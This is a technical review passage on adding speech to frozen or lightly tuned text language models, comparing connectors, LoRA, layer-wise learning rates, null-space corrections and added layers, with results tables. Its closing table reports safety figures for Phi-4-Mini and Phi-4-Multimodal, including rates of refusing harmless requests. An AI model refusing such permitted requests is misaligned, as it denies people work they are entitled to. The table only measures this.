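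A 2-billion-weight speech branch takes a lot of computation to run. When the system produces one speech token per step, it takes 1.07 seconds to make its first sound and generates speech slightly slower than it plays. Hu and colleagues therefore trained the post-decoder to predict four speech tokens at once. This cut the delay to 0.39 seconds and the time to generate a second of speech to 0.3 seconds, with little change in accuracy. All the training speech came from a commercial synthesiser, and the researchers don't claim that the voice is expressive.

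### Frame rate and representation

A frozen backbone is also a useful experimental control. If the backbone trains along with the connector, a better score may come from better speech vectors or from changes to the text model, and it is hard to tell which. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen3-4B and varied only how they presented speech to it.

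They started from the mismatch in length. Read English averages 3.32 text tokens a second in their data, so a stream of 50 speech tokens a second is about 15 times as long as its transcript. Shortening the stream normally discards information, which would spoil the comparison. To prevent that, they held the information rate constant:

R = r × n × log₂ K = 600 bits a second,

where r is the number of frames a second, n the number of codes in each frame, and K = 4,096 the number of values that each code can take. A code therefore carries 12 bits. At 50 frames a second, one code per frame is enough. At 4.17 frames a second, each frame needs twelve codes, and at 2.08 it needs twenty-four. A small two-layer network predicts all the codes of a frame together. Replacing it with a plain linear layer raised word errors in synthesis from 1.8% to 10.2%.

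Transcription worked best at middle rates of about 4 to 12.5 frames a second. Speech generation got steadily worse as the rate fell, with a sharp drop once the speech sequence became about as short as the text. Spoken question answering, which needs both skills, peaked at 4.17 and 6.25 frames a second. The best rate scored up to four times as high as the worst, although every rate carried the same number of bits.

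The researchers then checked whether length alone can impair a frozen text model. They stretched or shortened sequences of ordinary text embeddings by interpolating between neighbours, then tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark. Accuracy stayed above 50% for lengths from 0.8 to 2.2 times the original and fell sharply at shorter lengths. Rates of 4.17 and 6.25 frames a second correspond to 1.3 and 1.9 times the average text length, which are within that range. At 3.13 frames a second, many recordings of fast speech would fall below it. This is good evidence that sequence length matters, but the limits aren't strict, since Freeze-Omni feeds its backbone 12.5 vectors a second, nearly four times the text rate, and still answers most of the Llama Questions correctly. Interpolation is also a crude way to lengthen a sentence, and a trained connector can do better.

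The second experiment asked where in the backbone speech should resemble text. Ye and colleagues added a loss that pulls the average hidden state for a recording towards the one for its own transcript and away from those for other transcripts. They tried it at different depths, at 4.17 frames a second:

| Where speech is matched to text | Score on Llama Questions |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 23.3 |
| Input embeddings | 21.7 |
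| A quarter of the way up | 25.0 |
| Halfway | 30.7 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 27.7 |

Matching speech to text halfway through the frozen backbone gave a gain of 7.4 points. Because the backbone could not adapt, the gain came entirely from better input. The more obvious approach, making the connector's output resemble text embeddings, did not help.

These scores are far below Freeze-Omni's 72% because the model has to answer directly in speech tokens, without writing a text answer first. In this setting, Ye and colleagues list Moshi at 21.0 and a 9-billion-weight model trained on 600 billion tokens at 50.7. Their system reached 39.3 with a larger frozen backbone, Qwen3-8B, and 2,500 hours of speech. They acknowledge that freezing may limit how well the system can perform. A trainable backbone might learn to handle 50 frames a second, so they recommend their preferred rate only for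 frozen models. So far, they have tested it only on the Qwen3 family and in English.

### Whether freezing limits hearing and tone

The main objection to freezing is that a model trained only on text has never had to interpret a sigh, a sarcastic tone or a dog's bark. If its weights can't change, it may never learn to, and it may be unable to control the emotion in its own voice. Freeze-Omni seems to support this objection, since it lists emotion understanding and richer speaking styles as future work. But the encoder may be partly responsible, because it was trained only on transcription, which does little to make it preserve the speaker's mood.

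Kubo and colleagues' three versions allow a more direct test because they share a backbone, an audio encoder and training data. The first uses a thin connector and a frozen backbone. The second replaces the connector with an injector, a larger network that writes into the backbone's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results that every layer reads when processing later tokens. The injector can therefore influence each layer directly, whereas a connector supplies only the input to the first. The third version has the thin connector and the LoRA correction that ruined performance on GSM8K. All figures are error rates, so lower is better.

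| Version | Transcription, harder audiobook test | Questions about everyday sounds | Recognising the acoustic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin connector, frozen backbone | 4.25% | 62.6% | 52.9% |
| Injector, frozen backbone | 3.91% | 47.1% | 41.7% |
| Thin connector, LoRA on the backbone | 4.01% | 45.4% | 32.7% |

With the thin connector, freezing the backbone barely affects transcription but greatly reduces performance on other sounds. The injector removes nine tenths of this disadvantage on questions about sounds and a little over half of it on acoustic scenes, which suggests that the thin connector caused most of the loss. Some of the remaining 9 points on scenes may be due to freezing, though Kubo and colleagues suspect the injector's design, which concentrates on short stretches of audio. The injector's word error rate on recordings longer than 25 seconds was above 100% until the team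 matched the scale of its outputs to the backbone's and varied the position signals during training. It then fell to 4.7%. The comparison uses one very small backbone, so the size of the gap in larger models is unknown.

The training objective can matter even more than the connector. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Speech Decisions Without Decoding*, connected a frozen speech encoder to a frozen Qwen3-32B and trained only the connector. They began with a common method, training the connector so that the model's output probabilities for a recording match those it gives for the transcript. The transcript contains no clue to the speaker's gender, so when the question is about gender, the target is a guess and the training rewards guessing. After 6,000 steps on recordings chosen for this task, the model was right 53% of the time. More gender data, a higher learning rate and a fresh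 connector made no difference.

The researchers then changed only the loss, training the model on the correct answer letter with the same recordings and schedule. Accuracy at naming the speaker's gender rose to 88% or 89%, depending on the connector. Accuracy on four emotions rose from about 28%, close to chance, to 72% with one connector and 86% with the other. Before this change, a simple classifier could already identify gender from the connectors' outputs with at least 96% accuracy and emotion with about 88%. So the information had been reaching the frozen backbone, but the old loss had not trained the connector to present it in a form the backbone would use.

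This is strong evidence that a frozen backbone can use tone, although it comes from multiple-choice questions rather than conversation. Some of the learning also generalized poorly. One connector scored 88% on the team's own gender test but only 60% on an independent one. The other connector's score on the independent test rose to 90% when ordinary content tasks were mixed with both kinds of speaker question.

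However, the mixed training lowered the model's score by 16 points on a separate set of 100 spoken questions about facts, logic and mathematics. Almost all of the drop was on factual questions in real recordings. The backbone was frozen, so its answers to typed questions could not have changed. The connector had become worse at conveying content. Freezing the backbone protects the text model from forgetting, but the new parts can still lose skills, and this loss shows up only in spoken tests.

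In conversation, a model must respond to an emotion as well as name it. *FreezeEmpath* (Hong, Zhou and Feng, 2026) keeps Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct frozen and adds a connector that carries the words and a separate extractor that condenses the speaker's tone into a single vector. The researchers first trained the extractor to support emotion recognition, using about 110,000 labelled recordings. Recordings of emotional requests with suitable replies are scarce, so they paired a neutral spoken request with the emotion vector from another recording. The training target was the reply the frozen model wrote when that emotion was stated in words.

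FreezeEmpath averaged 70.1% on six emotion recognition tests, against 63.3% for the next best model. GPT-4o rated its written replies 7.63 for empathy, against 6.58 for the best of four rival systems. When the researchers left out the substitute conversations, emotion recognition improved slightly, to 71.8%, but empathy fell to 6.64. The model could recognise sadness without its reply reflecting it. Hong and colleagues credit the recognition result mainly to their larger supply of emotion data, so it shows only that freezing did not prevent good recognition.

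FreezeEmpath did this without giving weaker factual answers. It averaged 57.8% on three sets of spoken questions when it answered in text, about the same as Kimi-Audio (57.5%), which trained on far more speech. LLaMA-Omni2, which has the same speech-to-text structure and training data but trains the backbone, averaged 49.4%. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to freezing, but FreezeEmpath also trained on answers that its own backbone had written, which may explain part of the difference.

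The system's speech was also expressive. Its speech decoder trained on synthetic replies in suitable emotional tones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the sound of its answers at 7.24, compared with 6.15 for the best competing system. The frozen backbone generated the words, and the decoder learned to voice them from the backbone's hidden states. The system handles only emotion, not age, gender or other traits of the speaker.

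Kang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Frozen Large Language Models Can Perceive Paralinguistic Aspects of Speech*, trained an encoder so that a frozen model's reply to an expressive recording matched its reply to a transcript that noted the speaker's style. The model's answers were better and more empathetic than those of several baselines. *Dual Information Speech Language Models for Emotional Conversations* (2025) also reports that frozen models can use both words and tone once the two are separated. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) finds that tone is strongly represented in the audio encoders of every model it examined, though some of the models still judged tone mostly from the words.

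A developer whose frozen model doesn't respond to tone can test the other parts of the system in order. If a simple classifier can't detect emotion in the encoder's output, the encoder or its training data is at fault. If the classifier succeeds there but fails after the connector, the connector is discarding the information. If it succeeds in both places, the developer can change the training objective next. There is good reason to suspect the frozen weights only when the encoder, connector and training objective are all sound. The developer could then unfreeze the weights after a first stage, as *MOSS-Speech* (2025) does after speech pre-training. Another option is to insert new trainable layers, which in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* can be removed to recover the original model exactly.

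## LoRA and layer-wise learning rates

A developer who finds that a frozen backbone can't learn enough from speech may let its weights change but restrict how they change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most common way to do this. The original weight matrices stay fixed, and a small trained correction works alongside each of them. For an input vector x, a layer with original weights W then gives

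y = Wx + (α/r) B A x.

The matrix A has r rows and turns x into r numbers. B has r columns and turns those numbers into a correction to the layer's output. The number r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Developers normally start B at zero, so the model begins training with exactly its original behaviour.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a common size in models with around 8 billion weights, has 16.8 million weights, and full fine-tuning changes all of them. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, or 1/128 as many. This saves a great deal of memory during training. Many developers of speech models also hope that such a small correction will leave text abilities mostly intact.

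### Why a small correction can still do harm

Low rank limits how LoRA can change a layer. A rank-16 correction depends only on the part of x that lies in the space spanned by the 16 rows of A, so the layer's output stays the same for any input orthogonal to all of those rows. The correction can change the output only within a 16-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional output space.

LoRA limits the rank of the weight change but not its size. For example, a rank-1 correction has the form s · b (a · x), where a and b are vectors of length 1 and s is a learned strength. Suppose x and the original output Wx both have length 1, and x has a component of only 0.1 along a. If training raises s to 20, the correction has length 2, twice that of the original output. The factor α/r doesn't prevent this, because training can make the entries of A and B larger.

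Low rank also doesn't prevent the correction from responding strongly to typed prompts, and the speech loss doesn't penalise it for doing so. Such a response is quite likely, because the connector learns to map speech into the input space that the backbone already uses for words, so directions that are useful for speech will often be ones that typed prompts use too. As long as the correction stays attached, it changes the answers to both spoken and typed prompts.

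Whether LoRA preserves text ability therefore depends on what the training happens to do, and only measurements can settle it.

### Which weights text ability depends on

The most detailed case for LoRA in a speech model comes from *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, by Chao Wang, Rui-Chen Zheng, Yang Ai and Zhen-Hua Ling. They trained LLaMA-Omni in two sizes, on Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and studied only the stage that teaches the model to understand speech. The later stage, for speech generation, leaves the backbone frozen. LLaMA-Omni uses a connector and adds no speech tokens, so any change in its typed answers must come from updates to the backbone's existing weights.

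The researchers define the importance of a weight θᵢ as the change in the loss L, over a set of examples D, when that weight becomes zero:

Iᵢ = | L(D, θ) − L(D, θ with θᵢ = 0) |.

Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of several billion weights. They use a first-order approximation instead:

Iᵢ ≈ | (∂L/∂θᵢ) · θᵢ |.

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, and θᵢ is the distance the weight would have to move to reach zero. Ordinary backpropagation computes the derivatives for all weights at once, so the estimate takes little compute.

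To check it, the team computed scores on one thirtieth of the training data, set 3% of the weights to zero, and measured perplexity on 500 examples outside the training set. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

| Model and input | Intact | Top 3% removed | Bottom 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
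|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, speech | 2.08 | 114,000 | 2.18 | 3.85 |
| 1B, text | 3.65 | 268,000 | 3.81 | 6.39 |
| 8B, speech | 1.75 | 272,000 | 1.76 | 3.54 |
| 8B, text | 3.12 | 260,000 | 3.19 | 5.47 |

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 260,000 is worse than giving every token the same probability. Removing the lowest-scoring weights has little effect. The estimate clearly separates important weights from unimportant ones, but how this relates to forgetting is less clear, because training changes weights slightly instead of removing them.

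The team then added up the importance for text in each layer, before and after full fine-tuning on speech. In the original 1B model, importance is highest in the later-middle layers. After speech training, it peaks in much earlier layers and declines sharply in the layers after that. In the original 8B model, importance peaks in the earlier-middle layers. Speech training mostly preserves the shape of the curve but lowers importance in every layer. In both models, the middle layers and the last few layers lose relative importance.

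Wang, Zheng, Ai and Ling propose that this shift is the main internal cause of lost text ability. Their accuracy figures don't fit this explanation well. The 1B model had the more severe shift, but full fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on two sets of typed questions by only 0.7 and 2.4 points, compared with 4.7 and 3.0 points for the 8B model. The general drop in the 8B model's importance scores could also have a harmless cause. The score includes the gradient, which tends to shrink as a model fits its training examples better, and the scores came from those same examples. The shift is a side effect of speech training, but the study doesn't show that it causes the forgetting.

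### Slowing down the important layers

If changes to important layers do the damage, a developer can make those layers learn more slowly. The study multiplies the learning rate of layer i by

m(i) = 1 − λ · (I(i) − I_min) / (I_max − I_min), with λ = 0.4.

I(i) is the total importance of the layer's weights in the original text model, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest totals across all layers. Every weight stays trainable. The least important layer trains at the full learning rate, a layer midway between I_min and I_max at 80% of that rate, and the most important layer at 60%.

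The researchers compared this rule with full fine-tuning and with LoRA on all attention and feed-forward matrices. The LoRA rank was 8 for the 1B model and 16 for the 8B model, with α set to twice the rank. The training data consisted of spoken requests with assistant-style replies from VoiceAssistant-400K and Spoken-Alpaca-GPT4. The scores are accuracy in percent, and all answers are text.

| Model and method | Llama Questions, typed | Llama Questions, spoken | Web Questions, typed | Web Questions, spoken |
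|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no speech training | 74.0 | – | 44.5 | – |
| 1B, full fine-tuning | 73.3 | 66.7 | 42.1 | 29.1 |
| 1B, layer-wise rates | 73.7 | 68.3 | 43.8 | 30.2 |
| 1B, LoRA | 73.7 | 70.3 | 42.9 | 33.5 |
| 8B, no speech training | 84.7 | – | 58.7 | – |
| 8B, full fine-tuning | 80.0 | 72.0 | 55.7 | 38.7 |
| 8B, layer-wise rates | 81.3 | 73.3 | 57.6 | 39.6 |
| 8B, LoRA | 81.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 | 42.9 |

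Layer-wise learning rates preserve slightly more text ability than LoRA, but LoRA gives better results on spoken questions. On typed Web Questions, the 8B model loses 3.0 points with full fine-tuning, 2.0 with LoRA and 1.1 with layer-wise rates. On the spoken version, LoRA scores 4.2 points higher than full fine-tuning, while layer-wise rates score only 0.9 higher.

Some of these differences are too small to rely on. Web Questions has about 2,000 test questions, so the 95% margin on the difference between two models is about ±1.4 points if they differ in correctness on 10% of the questions. The 3-point loss from full fine-tuning is probably real, but the 0.9-point difference between LoRA and layer-wise rates on typed questions could be chance. Llama Questions has 300 questions, so the difference between 81.3 and 81.0 is one answer.

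In the 8B results, layer-wise learning rates preserved the most text ability but barely improved performance on spoken questions. LoRA improved it a lot despite preserving less text ability, so most of its advantage with speech must come from something other than preserving text ability. These results give little support to the study's conclusion that keeping text ability is essential for understanding speech well.

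Wang, Zheng, Ai and Ling offer a structural explanation. Heatmaps of the weight matrices show important weights clustered along certain rows and columns. A low-rank correction naturally forms similar patterns, and LoRA's changes show them more clearly than the changes from layer-wise rates do. They infer that LoRA suits the way the model stores its knowledge. But a correction that concentrates on the same rows and columns as the important weights could also easily damage them, so the resemblance is a poor explanation for why text ability survives, though it could explain why LoRA learns speech efficiently.

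None of the layer-wise multipliers exceeds 1, so the rule lowers the average learning rate as well as redistributing it across layers. A developer might get the same benefit by lowering the learning rate equally in every layer. The study doesn't include a run that does this, so it doesn't show whether the choice of layers matters.

The team also varied LoRA's rank in the 8B model:

| Test | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 24 |
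|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Questions, typed | 81.3 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Web Questions, typed | 56.3 | 56.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama Questions, spoken | 74.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| Web Questions, spoken | 41.7 | 42.9 | 40.1 |

In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 24 trains little more than 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning. Yet both typed scores are lower than with full fine-tuning, by 0.7 and 1.0 points. The researchers suspect overfitting or too much disruption of the original knowledge, but they test neither explanation, and differences this small may be noise. Still, the result fits the earlier point about size, that a low-rank correction can cause as much forgetting as an unrestricted one.

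Both tests require short factual answers. The study does not test instruction following, mathematics or refusals, and LLaMA-Omni itself lost the most in instruction following.

### Why LoRA fails in other studies

Hsiao and colleagues also used LoRA, at rank 64 on the self-attention matrices. Without any other countermeasure, their model's accuracy on typed Web Questions fell from 61.5% to 3.6%. In the parameter-importance study, the 8B model's accuracy on questions from the same benchmark fell from 58.7% to 56.7% with LoRA.

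*VoiceTextBlender* (Peng, Puvvada and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant trained with LoRA on speech data alone, whose scores in school mathematics and complex reasoning fell almost to zero. The decline with LoRA was milder in *SSR* (2024), which presents a connector that compresses speech to about the length of its text. The researchers froze the finished connector and trained Llama 3 on audiobooks, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. Full fine-tuning quickly improved the model's ability to pick the plausible ending of a spoken story but drastically reduced its score on the knowledge test MMLU. With LoRA, the MMLU score fell more slowly, but the model also learned less about speech.

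The set-ups differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Rank | Learning rate | Speech training | New speech tokens | Effect of LoRA on typed ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-importance study, 8B | 16 | As in LLaMA-Omni | Spoken requests with assistant-style replies | No | Loses 2.0 points on Web Questions |
| *SSR* | 256 | 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning | Predicting the text of 50,000 hours of audiobooks | No | Steady decline, slower than with full fine-tuning |
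| Hsiao and colleagues | 64 | 10⁻⁵ | Transcribing and reciting 960 hours of audiobooks, then spoken questions | 10,000 | Loses 57.9 points on Web Questions |
| Peng and colleagues, speech-only variant | 32 | 10⁻⁴ | Mostly transcription and translation | No | Near zero on two of four tests |
| *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* | 144 and 356 | 10⁻⁴ | Transcribing 48,000 hours of speech | Yes | As large a loss as with full fine-tuning |

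The results for full fine-tuning help to explain the conflict. In the parameter-importance study, it lowered scores by no more than 5 points on either test, and LoRA prevented about a third of the loss. In *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, full fine-tuning lowered scores by more than 20 points on average, and high-rank LoRA did no better. The models and tests differ, but LoRA can't explain the gap between the full fine-tuning results, since neither run used it. Most of the disagreement must come from how much the speech training damaged text abilities.

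Rank is the only one of the possible explanations that anyone has tested directly in a speech model with the data held fixed, and only at ranks 8, 16 and 24. The effect was a couple of points. Going from 24 to 32 seems unlikely to turn such a small loss into the collapse that Peng and colleagues saw. Very high ranks might matter more, since at rank 256 LoRA trains one eighth as many weights as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains. But *SSR* reports a partial benefit at rank 256, so high rank alone doesn't make LoRA useless.

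Some evidence suggests that the amount of training matters. In *SSR*, MMLU scores kept falling as the number of updates grew. Peng and colleagues also trained a version with the backbone frozen at first and LoRA added for only 15,000 steps, instead of using LoRA from the start for 100,000 steps. It kept most of its complex reasoning ability but still lost most of its mathematical ability. This comparison doesn't isolate the amount of LoRA training, because the connector had already learned to process speech before LoRA began. Even 15,000 steps is a lot of training. At the batch size of the main VoiceTextBlender model, it covers 3.8 million speech examples, nearly ten times the size of the whole VoiceAssistant-400K collection, judging by its name.

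A test after a fixed number of steps can also fall during a temporary drop in performance. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) distinguishes temporary drops early in fine-tuning from lasting loss of ability, and notes that a model may recover from a large early drop. Testing a model only before and after training can't show which of the two occurred.

Narrow tasks and rigid answers are probably the most important factor, though the evidence is indirect. In the parameter-importance study, the model was trained to answer spoken requests as an ordinary assistant would, which is close to what the typed tests measure. A model that learns only to transcribe gets no such practice. Peng and colleagues used one fixed instruction for every example of the same task and language, which does little to reward close attention to instructions. The narrowness that matters seems to be in the task rather than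 the subject matter, since Cuervo and colleagues found that covering more subjects did not reduce forgetting.

Lu and colleagues also suspect rigid answer formats. Despite using LoRA, SALMONN lost half of its instruction-following ability and LTU-AS, another early speech model, lost 54.9%. When a request to transcribe speech included an unrelated formatting rule, the word error rate of LTU-AS rose from 17.3% to 178.7% because it made up text that nobody had said. Three models trained on replies from their own text models lost between 3.6% and 17.9%. The models differ in backbone and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of answer format. Better evidence comes from a single training run by Hsiao and colleagues, in which text ability fell most steeply while the model learned to recite and recovered a little once written answers returned. The same weights were trainable throughout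 while the task changed, although the order of the stages may have mattered too.

Learning rate might explain the conflict, but none of these studies varies LoRA's learning rate with everything else fixed. Hsiao and colleagues' model collapsed even though they used a rate ten times lower than Peng and colleagues did, so a high rate isn't necessary for a collapse, but it may still make one worse. The layer-wise experiment suggests that lower rates preserve more text ability under full fine-tuning.

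New speech tokens aren't necessary for a collapse either. Peng and colleagues added none, and neither did Kubo and colleagues, whose LoRA version lost nearly all of its ability in school mathematics. Adding tokens could still increase the damage. Hsiao and colleagues also trained parts of the backbone in full, so their result isn't a test of LoRA alone. A run with the same tokens and fewer fully trained layers would show how much the tokens and the full training each contribute. Wang, Zheng, Ai and Ling plan to extend their own analysis to models with an expanded vocabulary.

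A direct test would replace the assistant replies in the LLaMA-Omni set-up with transcripts and keep the recordings, rank, learning rate and number of updates the same. If accuracy on typed input collapsed, the task would be the cause. Until someone runs this test, a developer should assume that LoRA gives modest protection when speech training resembles ordinary conversation, and little or none during long training on transcription.

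### Keeping the correction away from text

Since plain LoRA may choose directions that text depends on, researchers have tried to rule those directions out. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) does this for text models that have learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Applied to a speech model, the method would work as follows:

1. Run the original text model on typed prompts and store the hidden states that enter a layer. They form the rows of a matrix H.
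2. Find the directions that those states don't use. These form the columns of a matrix N, with HN = 0.
3. Train a correction of the form ΔW = B C Nᵀ, in which B and C can change and N stays fixed.

For any stored state h, Nᵀh is zero, so ΔWh is zero whatever values B and C take. This restriction is built into the form of the correction, so no penalty term has to compete with the speech loss. In practice, hidden states usually have some component in every direction, so the method uses directions in which the stored states' components are very small. These directions form only an approximate null space, so the protection is also approximate.

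*Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) uses the same idea more loosely. Its method, LoRA-Null, starts the correction in the null space of the original model's activations, but training can then move it out of that space. Freezing the matrix A prevents this, and the frozen version retained more of the original knowledge in tests on Llama models fine-tuned for mathematics, code and instruction following.

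*OPLoRA* (2025) needs no stored text. It breaks the original matrix W into its singular directions, which are pairs of input and output directions ranked by how strongly W links them. If the columns of U and V are the k strongest output and input directions, the correction is

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ) B A (I − VVᵀ).

The two outer factors remove everything that lies along the protected directions. The changed matrix therefore still maps each protected input direction v to exactly σu, where u is its output direction and σ is its strength. But following a typed instruction may depend on directions other than W's strongest ones, and a typed prompt that also has components outside V can still produce a different output.

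The measured benefits of a null-space restriction can be small. *Brainstacks* (2026) trains a series of LoRA corrections on a small text model, one subject after another, with and without the restriction. After the model had learned code, its loss on held-out chat data was 1.507 without the restriction and 1.477 with it. After mathematics, the losses were 1.839 and 1.778. The restriction therefore lowered chat perplexity by about 3% after code and 6% after mathematics. Most of the increase in chat loss between code and mathematics remained even with the restriction.

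*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) points to a reason for such leaks. The restriction protects a layer's response to particular inputs, but those inputs change when training alters the layers below. Suppose that a typed prompt used to reach the layer as h and now arrives as h + δ. The output then changes by

(W + ΔW)(h + δ) − Wh = ΔWh + (W + ΔW)δ.

The null-space restriction makes the first term zero but does not constrain the second. If the restriction were exact in every layer and the stored prompts covered all typed input, δ would also be zero. With approximate restrictions and a limited sample of prompts, small deviations can build up from layer to layer.

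Speech researchers have barely tested these variants. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) shows that LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning does. In the study, the recogniser Whisper learned Nafsan and then Lelepa, two languages of Vanuatu. With ordinary LoRA, its word error rate on Nafsan rose from 53.2% to 84.4% after it learned Lelepa. With full fine-tuning, the Nafsan rate was 45.7% after the same sequence, but the model scarcely learned Lelepa, where its error rate was 83.7%, compared with 68.6% for LoRA. The researchers also tried an orthogonal form of LoRA and report severe forgetting for the parameter-efficient methods. They measured the loss of a spoken language in a recogniser, so the result bears only indirectly on typed conversation.

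A null-space correction responds only to the part of a speech state that typed text doesn't use, which may limit it more in a speech model than in a text model learning a new subject. A good connector makes speech resemble text inside the backbone. This helps the backbone answer, but it leaves less of the signal in the directions the correction can use, so the correction could learn less about the words. It might work better for tone and emotion, if those leave traces in directions that written words don't use.

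## Adding parts that can be switched off for text

Null-space restrictions protect a model's behaviour on typed input only approximately. A developer can make the protection exact by putting everything the model learns about speech into separate weights and bypassing them when the input is text, so that only the original model processes it. Ordinary LoRA already allows this if the developer keeps the correction BA separate from the original matrix W. The losses in text ability described so far occurred with the correction applied.

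Bypassing the speech weights fully preserves the model's text abilities for users who only type. When the input includes a recording, those weights must run, so the bypass has no effect on how the model handles text.

### New layers among frozen ones

*Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, by Kazuki Yano, Jun Suzuki and Shinji Watanabe, adds new transformer layers to a frozen text model and trains only those layers and the embeddings of the new speech tokens. The researchers used two sizes of the text model SmolLM2 and increased the number of layers in each by a quarter, adding eight to the 32 layers of the 360-million-weight model and six to the 24 layers of the 1.7-billion-weight model.

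A new layer with random weights would garble the states on their way to the next frozen layer. To avoid this, the researchers start each new layer as an identity function, which passes its input on unchanged. Leaving out normalisation, a transformer layer computes

H = X + Attention(X)
Y = H + FeedForward(H),

where X is the layer's input and Y its output. Each new layer begins as a copy of the original layer before it, but with the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the feed-forward part set to zero. Both added terms are then zero, so Y = X. The layer can still learn. The two zero matrices receive a gradient from the first step, because their inputs aren't zero, and the copied weights behind them start to change once those matrices have moved away from zero.

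The team trained the models on 48,000 hours of transcribed English speech and no text-only data. The table below shows the results for the larger model. The word error rates are from the easier and harder halves of a standard audiobook test. The last column shows the change in average accuracy on eight text tests with the speech parts switched on.

| Method | Trainable weights | Word errors, easier half | Word errors, harder half | Change in text score |
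|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.87 billion | 2.3% | 5.6% | −32.6 |
| LoRA, rank 356 | 0.66 billion | 3.2% | 7.1% | −35.7 |
| New layers, evenly spaced | 0.66 billion | 2.4% | 5.5% | −8.3 |
| New layers, top and bottom quarters | 0.66 billion | 2.5% | 5.7% | −8.0 |
| New layers, top half | 0.66 billion | 2.9% | 6.3% | −2.7 |
| New layers, middle | 0.66 billion | 3.0% | 6.4% | −9.6 |
| New layers, bottom half | 0.66 billion | 2.9% | 6.3% | −10.5 |
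| Speech-specific layers, evenly spaced | 0.75 billion | 2.3% | 5.3% | −6.8 |

The original model averaged 69.0% on the eight text tests. Guessing would average about 34%, because five of the tests offer four options and three offer two. The model scored 36.5% after full fine-tuning and 33.4% after LoRA, so both methods had removed nearly all the ability these tests can measure, and the 3-point difference between them means little. The model with evenly spaced new layers kept about three quarters of the original model's margin above guessing.

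Removing the new layers and the speech tokens restores the original 69.0% exactly, but detaching the LoRA correction would do the same. The advantage of new layers over LoRA is that the model transcribes better and handles text far better while the speech parts are running. The comparison may exaggerate that advantage because the learning rate was a hundred times the one used for full fine-tuning in *SSR*. A lower rate might have preserved more text ability in the full fine-tuning and LoRA runs.

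The speech-specific layers use E-Branchformer, a design developed for speech recognition. It adds a convolutional branch, which picks up short patterns in the sound, alongside ordinary attention. Text tokens skip this branch but still pass through the new attention and feed-forward parts. With these layers, the larger model transcribed at least as well as with full fine-tuning, and its text score fell 79% less.

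### Where to put the new layers

Spacing the added layers evenly gives the best transcription, while placing them in the top half preserves the most text ability. Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe suggest that spreading the layers out gives them more capacity to adapt the model's states to speech but also disturbs the original computation more. Placing them in the bottom half gives the same word error rates as the top half but loses almost four times as much text ability, probably because changes near the input affect every frozen layer above them.

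Placing the new layers in the top half of the model, rather than spacing them evenly, raises word error rate by 0.5 to 0.8 points but loses 5.6 fewer points of text accuracy. If users type in one application and speak in another, the developer can bypass the new layers for typed input and choose the placement that transcribes best. Placing them in the top half makes more sense when the model has to handle text and speech together.

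The smaller model showed the same pattern but lost less, dropping 1.9 points with evenly spaced layers and 0.9 with layers in the top half. With even spacing, the smaller model lost about 8% of its ability above guessing, and the larger one lost 24%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the loss to shrink as models grow. With evenly spaced ordinary layers, the smaller model made more transcription errors than after full fine-tuning, while the larger one made about as many, so the gap in transcription did shrink.

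The experiment covers only speech recognition in English. Neither model holds a spoken conversation or produces speech, and the text tests don't measure refusals or multi-turn dialogue. The evidence on following instructions comes from three tasks using one recorded sentence, "A cold, lucid indifference reigned in his soul." Given a written instruction and a few worked examples, the version with speech-specific layers translated the sentence into French, simplified it and summarised it. The fully fine-tuned model repeated the word "in" each time. These results show that some ability to follow instructions survived training on transcription alone, but not how much.

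### LoRA that runs only for audio

Microsoft applied the same idea to a released model, Phi-4-Multimodal. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), it combines Phi-4-Mini, a frozen text model with 3.8 billion weights, with separate encoders and LoRA corrections for images and for audio. The audio correction has rank 320, covers all attention and feed-forward matrices, and contains 460 million weights.

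Microsoft first trained the audio encoder and connector on transcribed speech, with the language model frozen. It then froze the encoder and trained the connector and the LoRA correction on about 100 million weighted examples of transcription, translation, question answering, summarisation and audio understanding. This training lets the model answer spoken questions directly when the correction is switched on.

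The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* claims that language performance "remains unchanged for pure text inputs". The design supports this, but the published measurements don't fully confirm it. The tables of language and coding tests list Phi-4-Mini and leave out Phi-4-Multimodal. Both appear in the tables on text safety, where their scores differ:

| Text safety test | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-Multimodal |
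|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| Replies with harmful content, English | 3.75% | 4.0% |
| The same, with known jailbreaks in the prompt | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Replies with harmful content, average over eight languages | 3.91% | 5.06% |

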